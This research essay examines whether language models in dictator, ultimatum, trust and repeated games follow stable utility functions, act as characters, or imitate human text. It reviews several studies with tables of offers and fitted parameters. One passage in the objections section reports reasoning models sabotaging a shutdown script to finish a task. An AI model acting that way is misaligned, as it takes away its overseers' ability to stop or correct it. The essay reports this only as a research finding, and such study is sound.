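That result is only limited evidence against the utility reading. In a random-utility model with constant noise, multiplying the payoffs by ten also multiplies the utility gaps by ten, so a 62% preference becomes one of over 99%. Scaling may therefore change how often a model chooses an option, but it shouldn't reverse the model's preference. The effect of the characters is harder to explain. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more as a "selfish" character than as a "cooperative" one, and for Claude and Gemini the order reversed at larger scales. Constant noise around a fixed utility for each character wouldn't cause that reversal in a single round, although play over ten rounds is more complicated. The models may also have misread the small penalties. The prompts in different languages can't serve as paraphrases, because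 the Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties but told the model to maximise a reward.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports a different result in a game where models learned how similar the other player was to them. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference, so models are not always sensitive to payoff scale. Raising only the benefit that cooperation gave to the other player made models cooperate at lower levels of similarity. This pattern is roughly what we would expect if models maximised a utility function that counts the other player's payoff.

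### Objections to the test

People's choices change with wording, so a wording effect can't show that a model has no preferences. The test therefore includes human subjects for comparison. If people and the model shift together, the new wording may have changed the meaning of the choice, or the model may be imitating people, and the test can't distinguish these explanations. If only the model shifts, as one would expect with "BTC" and "Bitcoin", a difference in meaning is a poor explanation.

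Models can also respond less to rewording than people do. Chun and Elkins gave eight models decisions with explicit rules, such as refusing a mortgage to anyone with a credit score below 680. A moving story about an applicant's hardship had almost no effect (0.003 on a scale where studies of people typically find 0.3 to 0.8), while changes to the relevant facts usually changed the decision. A model imitating an ordinary loan officer should have been more lenient after reading the story, but one imitating the rulebook would not. Because the task rewards following rules, the result is weak evidence of how a model would divide money when no rule applies.

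A utility maximiser might misread a prompt, or the prompt might be ambiguous. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning models that sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a task. The behaviour largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. The researchers also asked leading models 175 clear questions 20 times each, and the models nearly always took the same position on a given question. Ordinary confusion should flatten the curve without moving the switching point, but a consistent misreading, such as taking penalties for rewards, would move it. Comprehension checks would catch many misreadings, so experimenters should exclude wordings that fail the check and report how many they excluded.

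Training can also make an imitator stable, and this objection is harder to answer. Fu and Barez trained a network to keep giving the same answers while they disturbed its internal activity to mimic the effect of paraphrases. This raised the model's success rate on its worst paraphrases by between 0.5 and 4 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The gain was small, but the method doesn't require the model to value outcomes. A low β has a similar effect, as the dictator game showed. Stability on familiar games is therefore weak evidence for a utility function. Unfamiliar payoffs near the switching point make the test harder to pass by habit, but they can't rule out an imitator that has learned to calculate as people do.

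Finally, utility may depend on more than payoffs. Capraro and colleagues argue that people's preferences can depend on the language used to describe an action, and Han and colleagues accept that their prediction of no change holds only if the penalties are the model's whole utility. This is a good reason to base the main test on paraphrases and treat reframings separately. It isn't a reason to dismiss every failure, because a utility that depended on whether the prompt contained "BTC" or "Bitcoin" would fit the choices only in the same empty sense as Shah's construction. The remedy is again to list the permitted influences, such as ownership or friendship, in advance.

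### How much each result would count

The best behavioural evidence for imitation would be if the trained model's switching points moved between paraphrases, people's did not, and the base model's probabilities had predicted which way the model's would move for new wordings. If this result had a 50% chance under the imitation reading and a 5% chance under the utility reading, it would favour imitation by ten to one. These percentages are guesses, but a large gap between them seems reasonable, because if the model were optimising a utility over payoffs, we would have no reason to expect the base model's probabilities to predict these shifts.

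If rewording moved the switching points in ways the base model didn't predict, the result would still count against a utility that depends only on payoffs. It would be weaker evidence for imitation, because the reward model may have scored answers differently under each wording, or some wordings may have suggested a different character. Shifts under rewording alone should therefore count as only weak evidence about which reading is right.

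Stable switching points and sensible responses to unfamiliar payoffs would favour the utility reading over recitation, but they might only double the odds, because a well-trained imitator could also pass. They would barely help distinguish the utility reading from the character reading, so the experimenter would have to change the character or look inside the network to do that. A model that ignored the payoffs would look more like one following a rule.

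A mixed result is quite possible. If the tuned model's log-odds rose by 0.3 for every one-unit rise in the base model's, and its choices also responded consistently to payoffs, neither reading would be fully right. The model would have kept some of the imitator's sensitivity to wording and also learned something about outcomes. A slope of 0.3 wouldn't mean that the model was 30% imitator, because incomplete training or a reward model that reacted to the wording could produce the same slope.

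## Fairness when a model divides money

The standard utility function for inequality aversion comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed it in 1999. It has two parameters. Envy is what a player loses, in dollars' worth of satisfaction, for each dollar by which the other player is ahead. Guilt is what she loses for each dollar by which she is ahead herself:

utility = own payoff − envy × (other player's lead) − guilt × (own lead),

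where the lead of whoever is behind counts as zero. Researchers have fitted this function to chat models' choices in the dictator game, so here the utility reading makes predictions that we can check.

### When a dictator gives half

Suppose a dictator with $100 considers keeping $80, which would put her $60 ahead of the recipient. If her guilt is 0.4, her utility is 80 − 0.4 × 60 = 56, more than the 50 from an even split. If her guilt is 0.6, her utility is 80 − 0.6 × 60 = 44, so she prefers to split evenly.

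In their Federal Reserve working paper, Cook and colleagues write the utility of giving away a share p of the pot as

v(p) = (1 − p) − α · max(1 − 2p, 0) − β · max(2p − 1, 0).

The dictator's lead is 1 − 2p, so α is guilt and β is envy. Fehr and Schmidt used the two letters the other way round, which causes trouble when we compare models with people. For gifts up to half, the last term is zero and the rest simplifies to

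v(p) = (1 − α) + (2α − 1) · p.

A dictator who doesn't enjoy having less than the other player gives half if α is above 0.5 and nothing if α is below 0.5. Up to half, increasing the gift raises her utility in the first case and lowers it in the second. At exactly 0.5, she is indifferent between all gifts from nothing to half. Beyond half, she loses money and also falls behind, so giving more can't raise her utility unless β is below −0.5, which would mean that she enjoys being behind.

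So the function predicts only two gifts, nothing and half, which are also the two most common human gifts. To match a population, we need a mixture of people with different levels of guilt. Fehr and Schmidt guessed that 40% of people have a guilt of 0.6 and the rest have 0.25 or none. Then 40% would give half and the others nothing, for an average of 20%, below the 28% in experiments. An individual gift of a fifth has to come from noise or some other motive.

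### Ten models and a pot of money

Cook and colleagues tested ten models with published weights, from Mistral, Microsoft, Google, Meta and the research institute AllenAI. In their version of the dictator game, Player A offers Player B a share of a pot. If B accepts, they split the pot as offered, and if B refuses, A keeps all of it. A loses nothing if B refuses, so a selfish A would offer nothing.

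As a check, the researchers also ran a "pie game", in which A divides the pot and B chooses which part to take. Even a selfish A should divide the pot equally in this game, so an even split is evidence of a social preference only in the first game. The eight models they report on divided the pot equally, at least roughly.

In each prompt, the model advised Player A, played as Player A, or divided the pot between itself and the user. Each model answered 120 prompts. The table gives average offers as a percentage of the pot, calculated from the researchers' regressions for prompts that didn't ask for a reason.

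| Model | Advising Player A | Playing as Player A | Dividing with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53.3 | 54.0 | 50.9 |
| Phi 4 | 52.3 | 44.9 | 53.9 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 29.8 | 44.3 | 36.1 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34.5 | 46.6 | 34.2 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 43.6 | 48.6 | 48.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.8 | 43.7 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5.7 | 51.2 | 29.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.1 | 44.5 | 46.4 |
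| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.5 | 1.5 | 19.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As Player A, eight of the ten models offered between 44% and 54%. Gemma 3 offered nothing in any role, and Maverick offered very little unless the user was the other player.

Both Mistral Small models and Scout advised offering almost nothing, but offered about half when they were players. This difference need not reflect a change of values, because the adviser prompt also stated that Player A wanted as many points as possible. Offering zero was therefore the correct advice, however much the model itself valued equality. OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral v0.3 unexpectedly advised offering about half, which would have lost their client about half the pot. They may have put equality above the client's stated goal, but it seems at least as likely that they repeated a familiar number.

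The last column gives little support to another possible explanation, that models give half because training has taught them to please the user. Maverick offered the user much more than it offered Player B, and Phi 4 offered somewhat more, but both Mistral Small models offered the user far less. A tendency to please the user also can't explain an even split with a Player B who isn't the user, unless the model predicts that the user will approve of fairness in general.

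### The estimates in plain numbers

Cook and colleagues fitted their utility function with the random-utility formula and published the estimates as logarithms. The numbers below are the exponentials of those estimates. Gemma 3 is missing because its offers never varied.

| Model | Guilt | Envy |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 |
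| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 |

For people, Cook and colleagues cite values that work out at 0.42 for guilt and 0.49 for envy, and they conclude that every model except Maverick is notably more averse to inequality than people. Their source, *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022), pooled 85 estimates from 26 articles and found a mean of 0.426 for envy and 0.290 for guilt. Cook and colleagues therefore almost certainly compared the human figure for envy with the models' figures for guilt, because the two papers swap the letters that stand for envy and guilt. The 0.49 matches neither mean.

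Correcting the mistake makes the contrast larger. The eight generous models have between 5 and 13 times the human guilt value of 0.29. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022), an updated review with 289 estimates, reports human envy of 0.467 and guilt of 0.331, which changes the contrast little.

The models' guilt values are also strange, because a player whose guilt is above 1 would destroy some of her own money to reduce her lead. With Phi 4's guilt of 1.48, someone who had $80 to another player's $20 would gain by burning a dollar, because she would lose $1 and feel $1.48 less guilt. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out such values as implausible, and the highest human estimate in the first review is 0.80. The game gave the models no way to burn money, so nobody saw them do it.

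The size of the estimates probably means very little. In the random-utility formula, only differences in utility divided by the noise λ affect the choice. Compared with an even split, giving x less than half lowers utility by (2α − 1) · x, and giving x more than half lowers it by (1 + 2β) · x. The predicted offers therefore depend on just two quantities,

(2α − 1) / λ and (1 + 2β) / λ,

but there are three unknowns. For Phi 4, the published estimates are a guilt of 1.48, an envy of 1.82 and a noise of 0.31. A guilt of 0.99, an envy of 0.66 and half the noise predict exactly the same offers. Unless the researchers used information that their equations leave out, the offers can't tell us how much guilt or envy a model has.

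Under this utility function, a model whose most common offer is half has a guilt parameter above 0.5. That is still higher than the human average, but it adds nothing to the observation that these models give half more often than people do.

The function can fit nearly any average offer but not every pattern of offers, though Cook and colleagues say it is flexible enough to rationalise essentially any behaviour in this game. If the envy parameter isn't negative, the fitted curve has a single peak, either at offering nothing or at offering half. Several models had peaks at both, partly because their offers depended on their role. One could fit a separate guilt parameter for each role, but then the function would no longer predict what a model does in a new role.

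### Half as a rule

Cook and colleagues take the models' preferences to be consistent because the size of the pot made no meaningful difference to the share offered. Their tables are weak evidence of this because they give the effect per dollar to only three decimal places. An effect of 0.0004 would appear as zero, but over a $500 range it would add 20 percentage points to the share. If the result is right, it fits the Fehr–Schmidt function, in which doubling both payoffs doubles the utility of every split and so leaves their ranking unchanged.

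But a model following the rule "always offer half" would also give the same share whatever the size of the pot, without taking inequality into account. Einwiller and colleagues note that human dictators tend to give a smaller share when the amount is larger, so a model that faithfully copied human choices should do the same. The result is therefore evidence against one kind of imitation, in which the model matches the distribution of human choices, but not against the model reciting a rule.

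The reasons that models wrote for their offers also suggest recitation. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by citing game theory, in which offers of 40% to 50% are commonly accepted, and claimed to be maximising its share. But a refusal in this game would have left Phi 4 with the whole pot. Its reasoning fits the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Gemma 3 made the same mistake when it justified a minimal offer on the grounds that the other player would probably take something rather than nothing.

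Both models seem to have mistaken the game in the prompt for the better-known ultimatum game. This is an easy mistake to make because the prompt describes a "bargaining game" with offers that the other player can accept or reject. The mistake also weakens the case for inequality aversion, because a selfish player who made it might offer 40% to avoid rejection.

A model's stated reason may have little to do with its choice. Asking for a reason changed each model's average offer by less than 7 percentage points. The explanations are not a reliable record of how the models chose, but they do show that the models could readily draw on the research literature.

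### Secretaries, accountants and misers

Cook and colleagues tried to shift the offers with personas and with new stories around the same game, as well as with control vectors, which change a network's activity directly. The personas were 60 fictional Americans from a dataset published by NVIDIA. Each had an age, a job, a home town and a short description, and they asked the model to think or respond as that person. Seven models each gave about 25,000 answers.

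The persona accounted for 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but for less than 6% in each of the other six models. Those six mostly kept offering near-even splits and changed the justification. When Mistral Small 3.1 played Kathleen, an accountant, it offered 45% and wrote that as an experienced accountant it valued fairness and balance. It also correctly wrote that it would keep the entire pot if the other player refused, but then added that its offer gave both sides an incentive to accept.

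This may be only weak evidence against the character reading, which predicts that a new character will bring new preferences. These descriptions include little about how a person treats strangers, and a secretary from Dallas and an accountant may well divide money in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues made a sharper comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by changing one word. The model gave 49.1% on average when told it was a generous decision maker, 22.1% when told it was selfish, and 46.4% when given neither word, as in the opening case. Its default is therefore close to its "generous" character, as we would expect if preference training had selected a considerate Assistant. But its "selfish" character is surprisingly generous, giving nearly as much as the average person. Either the Assistant's generosity carries over into other roles, or the word "selfish" only partly shifts the model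 from a habitual answer.

In the persona experiment, Gemma 3 gave nothing under its own name, citing rational self-interest, but gave some money when playing a fictional American. It seems to treat the game without a persona as an exercise with a textbook solution, and the persona version as a story about a person. A fixed utility function over payoffs would be the same in both versions.

### Rent, yen and foreign exchange

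The new stories keep the game's structure but reframe it, so a change in offers has several possible explanations. In one story, the user has returned from Japan with yen they could exchange at full value. An acquaintance wants to buy the yen, and the model suggests a discount. In another version, the buyer is the user's best friend.

Phi 4 suggested a discount of about 53% for the acquaintance, which means selling $1,000 worth of yen for $470. Few people would do that, but it is close to the discount that maximises Fehr–Schmidt utility for anyone whose guilt parameter is above 0.5. OLMo 2 suggested about 39%, the two Phi 4 reasoning models suggested 13% and 16%, and Gemma 3 suggested no discount. Replacing the acquaintance with a best friend didn't significantly change any model's discount. This fits a utility that depends only on payoffs, but not good imitation of people, who would probably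 give a best friend the better price.

Two other stories are about a landlord who can reduce a tenant's rent. A reduction of zero is again the selfish choice, and a reduction of half is the equal one. The five models' average reductions were between roughly 6% and 28%. Gemma 3, which had never given anything in the original game, gave about 12% or 13%. Phi 4, which had offered about half the pot and half the yen, gave only between 6% and 16%.

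This is better evidence for imitation than anything in the original game. Without noise, the Fehr–Schmidt function can't produce a gift of 12% at any level of guilt, but 12% is a believable rent reduction. The models seem to have picked up what is usual in rental agreements. A defender of the utility reading could reply that a tenant who pays the market rate has already received something of equal value, so an even split of the rent isn't a fair outcome. That is reasonable, but then utility depends on what the money is for, and someone has to specify in advance how it does. One of the two prompts also asked for a prediction of what the landlord would do rather than a choice.

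In the foreign-exchange story, a trader with a large position in euros and dollars can offer an institutional buyer a discount. Both Llama 4 models now gave nothing, and OLMo 2's average fell to under a tenth. The Phi 4 models have only 39 answers each, so their results are too imprecise to support much of a conclusion.

If the models had a utility that depended only on payoffs, these offers should have matched those in the original game. However, the story replaced a person with an institution, and a fair-minded person who shares $100 with a stranger might not want to share a currency position with a bank. Cook and colleagues chose their stories partly to increase social distance, which also makes people less generous. The models may therefore have responded as people would, and for the same reason.

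The model is also an adviser again in this prompt, which is about what the trader should do. When advising in the original game, Scout and Maverick recommended offers of 1% or 2%, so much of their apparent change may come from the role rather than the currency market.

The yen story helps separate these explanations because the buyer is a person and the model is still only advising. The offers recommended by the two Phi 4 reasoning models fell from 30% in the original game to 16% and from 35% to 13%, while OLMo 2's fell from 53% to 39%. A market setting seems to lower offers even when the beneficiary is somebody the user knows. Based on the models' reasoning, Cook and colleagues suggest that the new stories work partly by making models rely less on what they have learned about these games. If so, some of the generosity in the original game came from what the models had learned about how such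 experiments turn out.

### Plainer prompts and different assistants

In the game that Einwiller and colleagues used, the recipient can't accept or refuse an offer, which makes it harder for a model to confuse with the ultimatum game. In a typical prompt, the researchers gave the model $10 and told it to decide how to distribute the money between itself and a participant. They also reworded the task and varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation) one at a time, using eight versions of each. The models included GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

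Most models centred on half even here, so the even splits in the Federal Reserve study probably don't come only from confusion with the ultimatum game. Claude and DeepSeek stayed close to half under every condition, while Qwen kept more for itself more often than the others.

When the other models departed from half, they usually gave more. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money. Guilt about having more than the other player can't explain this, however strong it is, because a dictator who gives away 70% has less money than under an even split and creates an inequality against herself. The Fehr–Schmidt function can fit such gifts only as noise or by making envy negative, which would mean that the dictator likes having less than the other player. Altruism would fit better, and so would an assistant's habit of putting others first.

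Human raters may not want models to make very large gifts. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, participants thought a model acting for them in such games should be neither ungenerous nor too generous. The study didn't examine training ratings, but it suggests that such gifts may be a side effect of rewarding helpfulness in other tasks.

The units to be divided included litres of water and kilograms of rice. A person can eat the rice they keep, but a language model has no use for it. If the model's choice comes from a utility function that counts its own payoff, that payoff makes sense only for a character who eats. This problem doesn't arise if the model is repeating a rule about equal shares.

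Four of the system prompts came from the companies' products. The DeepSeek and Grok prompts made Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini noticeably more generous, while the Claude prompt had no significant effect. A short prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" usually changed little. None of these prompts altered the money at stake, so the shifts are evidence against the models maximising a utility that depends only on payoffs. They fit the character and imitation readings equally well.

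Gemini also became more generous as the amount grew, unlike people and the models in the Federal Reserve study. Some of its erratic behaviour could come from the scoring, because each model converted its own written answer into numbers and no second model checked the result.

### Four models beside human players

None of this compares whole distributions of choices, where an imitator of people should do best. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It sets 100 valid answers from each model for each of five decisions against human data from an earlier study by Mei and colleagues. The decisions were dividing $100 as a dictator, making an ultimatum offer, responding to one, contributing to a common fund, and playing a game of risk.

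In the dictator game, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen all gave significantly more than people did. Human gifts formed two clusters, but GPT-4o gave exactly $50 in all 100 runs, so it reproduced only one of them.

Across the five decisions, the models' answers also varied less than people's. Wang and colleagues divided the standard deviation for each decision by the range of possible answers and averaged the results, which gave 0.231 for people, 0.218 for Llama, 0.110 for Qwen, 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek. An imitator given preference training with a weak KL penalty would produce narrow answers like those of the last three models, and so would a utility maximiser with little noise.

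GPT-4o nevertheless passed the study's "Turing test" in every game. The test draws one answer from the model and one from a person, and compares how likely each is under the human distribution. A model that always gives a very common human answer does well, even though people's answers vary. Passing therefore shows that single answers look human, but not that the model reproduces the range of answers a group of people would give.

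Wang and colleagues also replaced free answers with a list of 21 options, usually $5 apart. This significantly changed the answers in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision. A model maximising a utility function based only on payoffs should answer the same way in both formats, unless the list omits its preferred answer. Personas changed the answers in about 36% of the combinations tested, and occupations had more effect than age, gender, education or ethnicity. Personas hardly mattered in the Federal Reserve study, so their influence probably depends on the model and on how much the prompt says about the person.

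The ultimatum game provides a test of the fitted utility functions on a new choice. A responder who receives s out of $100 has a utility of s − envy × (100 − 2s) if s is below 50, and refuses when this is negative. So she accepts only if

s ≥ 100 × envy / (1 + 2 × envy).

With the human average envy of 0.426, the lowest acceptable offer is about $23. GPT-4o was willing to accept $1 in all 100 runs, which requires an envy of about 0.01 or less. Llama and Qwen also accepted lower offers than people did, and DeepSeek was the only exception.

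A single utility function can still describe GPT-4o if its guilt parameter is above 0.5 and its envy parameter is close to zero. A player with these values minds being ahead but hardly minds being behind. Nunnari and Pozzi found that envy exceeded guilt in only 57 of the 140 pairs of human estimates, so this combination is less odd than it may seem. It also suits a courteous Assistant who shares freely and doesn't take offence. But a model could give the same two answers after learning from a textbook that people often share equally and that a rational responder accepts any positive amount.

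The same formula predicts that the models in the Federal Reserve study, with envy estimates between 1.10 and 3.30, should refuse any offer below $34 to $43, depending on the model. Cook and colleagues didn't test them as responders. If the models accepted $1 as readily as GPT-4o did, the envy estimates would be wrong, and the fitted functions would describe only the offers they were fitted to.

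## Reciprocity in repeated and trust games

A model can look fair by answering "half" whenever a prompt mentions sharing money. Looking reciprocal is harder because a reciprocal player considers what the partner did and why, so the same decision can require different answers after different histories.

### Putting kindness into a utility function

Suppose Ben can give Ana either 400 or 750 points, and gets 400 himself either way. If Ana gave him this choice by turning down 750 for herself and nothing for him, she did him a favour. If she turned down 550 each, she left him 150 points worse off. Any utility function that depends only on final payoffs, such as the Fehr–Schmidt function, predicts the same choice in both cases.

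In 1993 the economist Matthew Rabin proposed a way to include the partner's kindness. In a simplified version of his model,

utility = own payoff + c × k × (partner's payoff),

where c is how much the player cares about reciprocity and k is the partner's kindness. To find k, we take what the partner's act gives the player, subtract the midpoint of what the partner could have given, and divide by the range. After the favour, k = (400 − 200) / 400 = ½, so Ben gains 175c by choosing 750 for Ana. After the unkind act, k = (400 − 475) / 150 = −½, and he loses 175c by choosing it. If Ana had no say, k is zero and he is indifferent.

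Rabin's full model also includes beliefs. If Ana was sure that Ben would choose 750 for her, she gave up nothing by passing him the choice, so it was less of a favour.

Ben moves last and never meets Ana again, so only her past behaviour can make him treat her differently. Repeated games test reciprocity less directly, because a selfish player may also cooperate early on.

### Fifteen roles and four partners

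In an early experiment, first circulated in 2023, Phelps and Russell (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 could play a six-round prisoner's dilemma as a described character would (*The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*). Two cooperators earned $5 each and two defectors $3 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned $7 and the other player earned nothing.

Each prompt gave the model one of 15 roles, in five groups of three. The roles included a selfless philanthropist (altruistic), a ruthless equities trader (competitive) and a helpful assistant (neutral). For each role, the researchers drew 30 random combinations of letter case, option labels, option order, the partner's pronoun and whether the model had to explain itself. This made 450 simulated participants, and the researchers treated the differences between them as random effects. Every participant met four programmed partners. One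 always defected, one always cooperated, and two played tit-for-tat, copying the participant's previous move after opening with either cooperation or defection.

Averaged over partners and three versions of GPT-3.5, the altruistic roles cooperated 67% of the time, the cooperative roles 62%, the neutral ones 56%, the selfish ones 41% and the competitive ones 34%. The table shows rates for a typical participant in the June 2023 version, calculated from the study's estimates.

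| Role | Partner always defects | Tit-for-tat, defects first | Tit-for-tat, cooperates first | Partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 49% | 52% | 85% | 83% |
| Neutral | 38% | 41% | 69% | 66% |
| Selfish | 23% | 26% | 46% | 35% |
| Competitive | 21% | 24% | 38% | 23% |

The cooperative roles are missing because their cooperation rate against a constant defector didn't differ significantly from that of the neutral roles, and the study doesn't list the estimate. The cooperative roles responded most strongly to the partner's behaviour. Their odds of cooperating were 6.3 times higher with a constant cooperator than with a constant defector, compared with 3.2 times for the neutral roles.

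Both the role and the partner's behaviour mattered, but the neutral participants didn't strictly reciprocate. A player who opened with cooperation and then copied the partner would cooperate in 17% of rounds with the constant defector, 50% with the tit-for-tat partner who defects first, and 100% with the other two. GPT-3.5 cooperated more often than that with defectors and less often with cooperators. GPT-4 may behave quite differently, since Leng and Yuan cite work by Akata and colleagues in which it was unforgiving and selfish in repeated games.

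Some of the cooperation could be selfish. Against a tit-for-tat partner who opens with cooperation, defecting in every round earns $22, while cooperating five times and defecting in the last round earns $32. Against a constant cooperator, defecting throughout earns $42, while cooperating throughout earns $30. A selfish player could defect once to find out which partner it had, then exploit the constant cooperator. In the June version, the selfish and competitive roles did cooperate less with the constant cooperator than with the tit-for-tat partner, and the other roles didn't. If this difference is real, it is impressive role play, but the March and November versions showed no clear difference.

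The prompt also told the model that the goal was to earn as much money as possible and that its decisions should be consistent with its role. A philanthropist who keeps cooperating with a defector follows the second instruction at the expense of the first. A neutral participant who cooperates may be trying to earn money. The cooperation rates therefore don't show what GPT-3.5 would prefer without instructions.

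The model's apparent response to its partner could also come from copying the prompt. After each round, the prompt named the partner's choice, such as "Project Two", and the model had to answer with one of the same names. A text predictor that tends to repeat the last name it saw would look reciprocal. Randomising the names doesn't rule this out, because both players always shared them, but giving the partner's options different names from the model's would help.

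#### How much the wording mattered

The 450 participants varied widely in how often they cooperated, with a standard deviation of about 1 on the log-odds scale. If a typical neutral participant cooperated with a constant defector 38% of the time, a participant one standard deviation above that would cooperate 62% of the time, and a participant one standard deviation below it 19%. This variation is nearly as large as the effect of replacing the defector with a constant cooperator.

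Some of this variation comes from more than surface wording, because participants also differed in which of their group's three role descriptions they received and in whether they had to explain their choices. But the payoffs were the same for everyone, so a utility function that depended only on payoffs couldn't explain the variation. The analysis assumed that a participant's wording shifted cooperation equally with every partner, because the statistical models that relaxed this assumption failed to converge. We therefore can't tell whether rewording changed how the language model reciprocated or only how willing it was to cooperate in general.

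The November version followed its altruistic and selfish roles more literally. Altruistic participants cooperated at least 75% of the time whatever the partner did, and selfish participants' cooperation no longer varied significantly with the partner's behaviour. Phelps and Russell attribute the better grasp of altruism to preference training, though OpenAI may have changed much else between versions. They also suggest that a language model may have no wants of its own while a character it simulates does, which is close to the character reading. Their results fit that reading better than a utility reading with one fixed set of social preferences, because a sentence about a philanthropist or a trader changed both how much GPT-3.5 cooperated and how much its cooperation depended on the partner's behaviour.

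### Repaying trust

Repayment in a one-shot trust game is harder to explain by self-interest. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard through their public websites between November 2023 and January 2024. Both players started with 12 points. The sender could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, which the experimenters tripled, and the receiver could return any part of their new total. The human data came from 82 women in an earlier experiment with the same game.

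Without an assigned persona, all three models sent about half their points, as people did. But they returned between 23% and 32% of what they held, compared with 17% for people. A sender who passed on 8 points would leave the receiver with 36. The sender would get back about 6 from a typical person and from just over 8 to almost 12 from a model, and so would gain points only by trusting a model.

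Returning points could reflect inequality aversion rather than reciprocity. After a transfer of 8, the sender has 4 points and the receiver has 36, so a receiver who disliked being ahead would return some even if the transfer had been an accident.

The six-round game gives better evidence because it shows how players reacted to each other. The slopes in the table below relate the share one player passed on to the share the other had just passed. For example, when receivers returned 10 percentage points more, human senders sent about 14 points more in the next round.

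| Player | Sender's response to repayment | Receiver's response to the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.43 | 0.32 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Bard | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Claude | −0.23 | 0.10 |

The models hardly reacted, and Claude sent less after a generous repayment. In a variant where a die roll could end the game early, ChatGPT-4's slope as the receiver rose to 0.11 and Bard's fell to −0.15. Ou and colleagues conclude that the occasional signs of adaptation were probably random.

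The weak response is also evidence against inequality aversion. A receiver who always equalised the final payoffs would return 33% after a transfer of 4 points, 44% after 8 and 50% after 12, so inequality aversion alone would produce a slope of about 0.25. ChatGPT-4 returned an average of 51% in the first of the six rounds. A receiver who always gave back half of what they held would return about the same percentage, whatever the size of the transfer. This looks like the familiar "half" again, although an average can't prove that the model followed such a rule.

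The design may exaggerate the difference between models and people. In each request, a model played five six-round games against itself. Because it generated both players' moves, it may not have treated the partner's moves as something to react to. An experimenter could fix this by supplying the partner's moves one at a time, as Phelps and Russell did.

#### Selfish people and "selfish" models

Ou and colleagues then told the models to play as selfish or unselfish individuals, and compared them with people classed as selfish or unselfish by how much they had given in a dictator game. Selfish and unselfish people returned similar shares as receivers in the one-shot game, 18% and 20%. The models' returns differed much more between the two roles. Claude returned 0%, ChatGPT-4 7% and Bard 17% when playing selfish receivers, but they returned between 37% and 50% when playing unselfish ones.

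People in both groups also responded to their partners about equally strongly. Personas made ChatGPT-4's responses somewhat steadier, most clearly in the variant with the die, where its slope as an unselfish receiver was 0.28, close to the human 0.32. In the ordinary six-round game, that slope was only 0.03. Overall, changing the persona had roughly 2 to 2.5 times as much effect as changing the model.

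The models seem to have been acting out the word "selfish" rather than reproducing the behaviour of people who give little in a dictator game. This supports the character reading only if the character can be a stereotype. It fits the imitation reading at least as well, because stories about selfish people rarely mention that they repay trust about as well as everyone else.

### The same choice after a kind or unkind act

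Ben's choice comes from experiments that Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published in 2002. In *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, Leng and Yuan (2023) gave it and similar games to GPT-4, telling the model to imagine it was a participant in a lab experiment and to reason step by step. In three sets of games, GPT-4's options stayed the same while the partner's earlier options changed. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the outcome better for the partner.

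| GPT-4's alternatives | Partner had no choice | After a kind act | After an unkind act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 each, or 750 for the partner and 400 for itself | 87% | 47% | 33% |
| 400 each, or 750 for the partner and 375 for itself | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 800 for itself and nothing for the partner, or 400 each | 87% | 20% | 7% |

A utility function that depends only on final payoffs should give the same percentage across each row. Leng and Yuan fitted one to GPT-4's choices, and their estimates predict about 38% in all three columns of the top row. (This assumes the minus sign on their noise parameter is a mistake, since otherwise GPT-4 would tend to choose the option with lower utility.) So GPT-4 responded to something besides the final payoffs.

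However, an intention-based utility doesn't fit either. It predicts that a partner's kindness would raise the percentage above the level where the partner had no choice, but here kindness lowered it. In the top row, 94% of people chose 750 for a partner who had done them the favour, compared with 47% for GPT-4. (Leng and Yuan's text puts GPT-4's figure at about 20%, which would make the gap larger.) They conclude that GPT-4 shows weaker positive reciprocity than people, and suspect that it has trouble understanding intentions.

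They also conclude that GPT-4 readily punishes bad behaviour, but their results only weakly support this. The big fall in the table comes when the partner has any choice at all, and the difference between kind and unkind acts is much smaller. All the percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs of each game. If so, the kind and unkind columns differ by at most two runs in any row, which chance could easily explain. The unkind act in the bottom row wasn't harmful, because GPT-4 could still choose the outcome its partner had turned down, which gave GPT-4 800 and the partner nothing.

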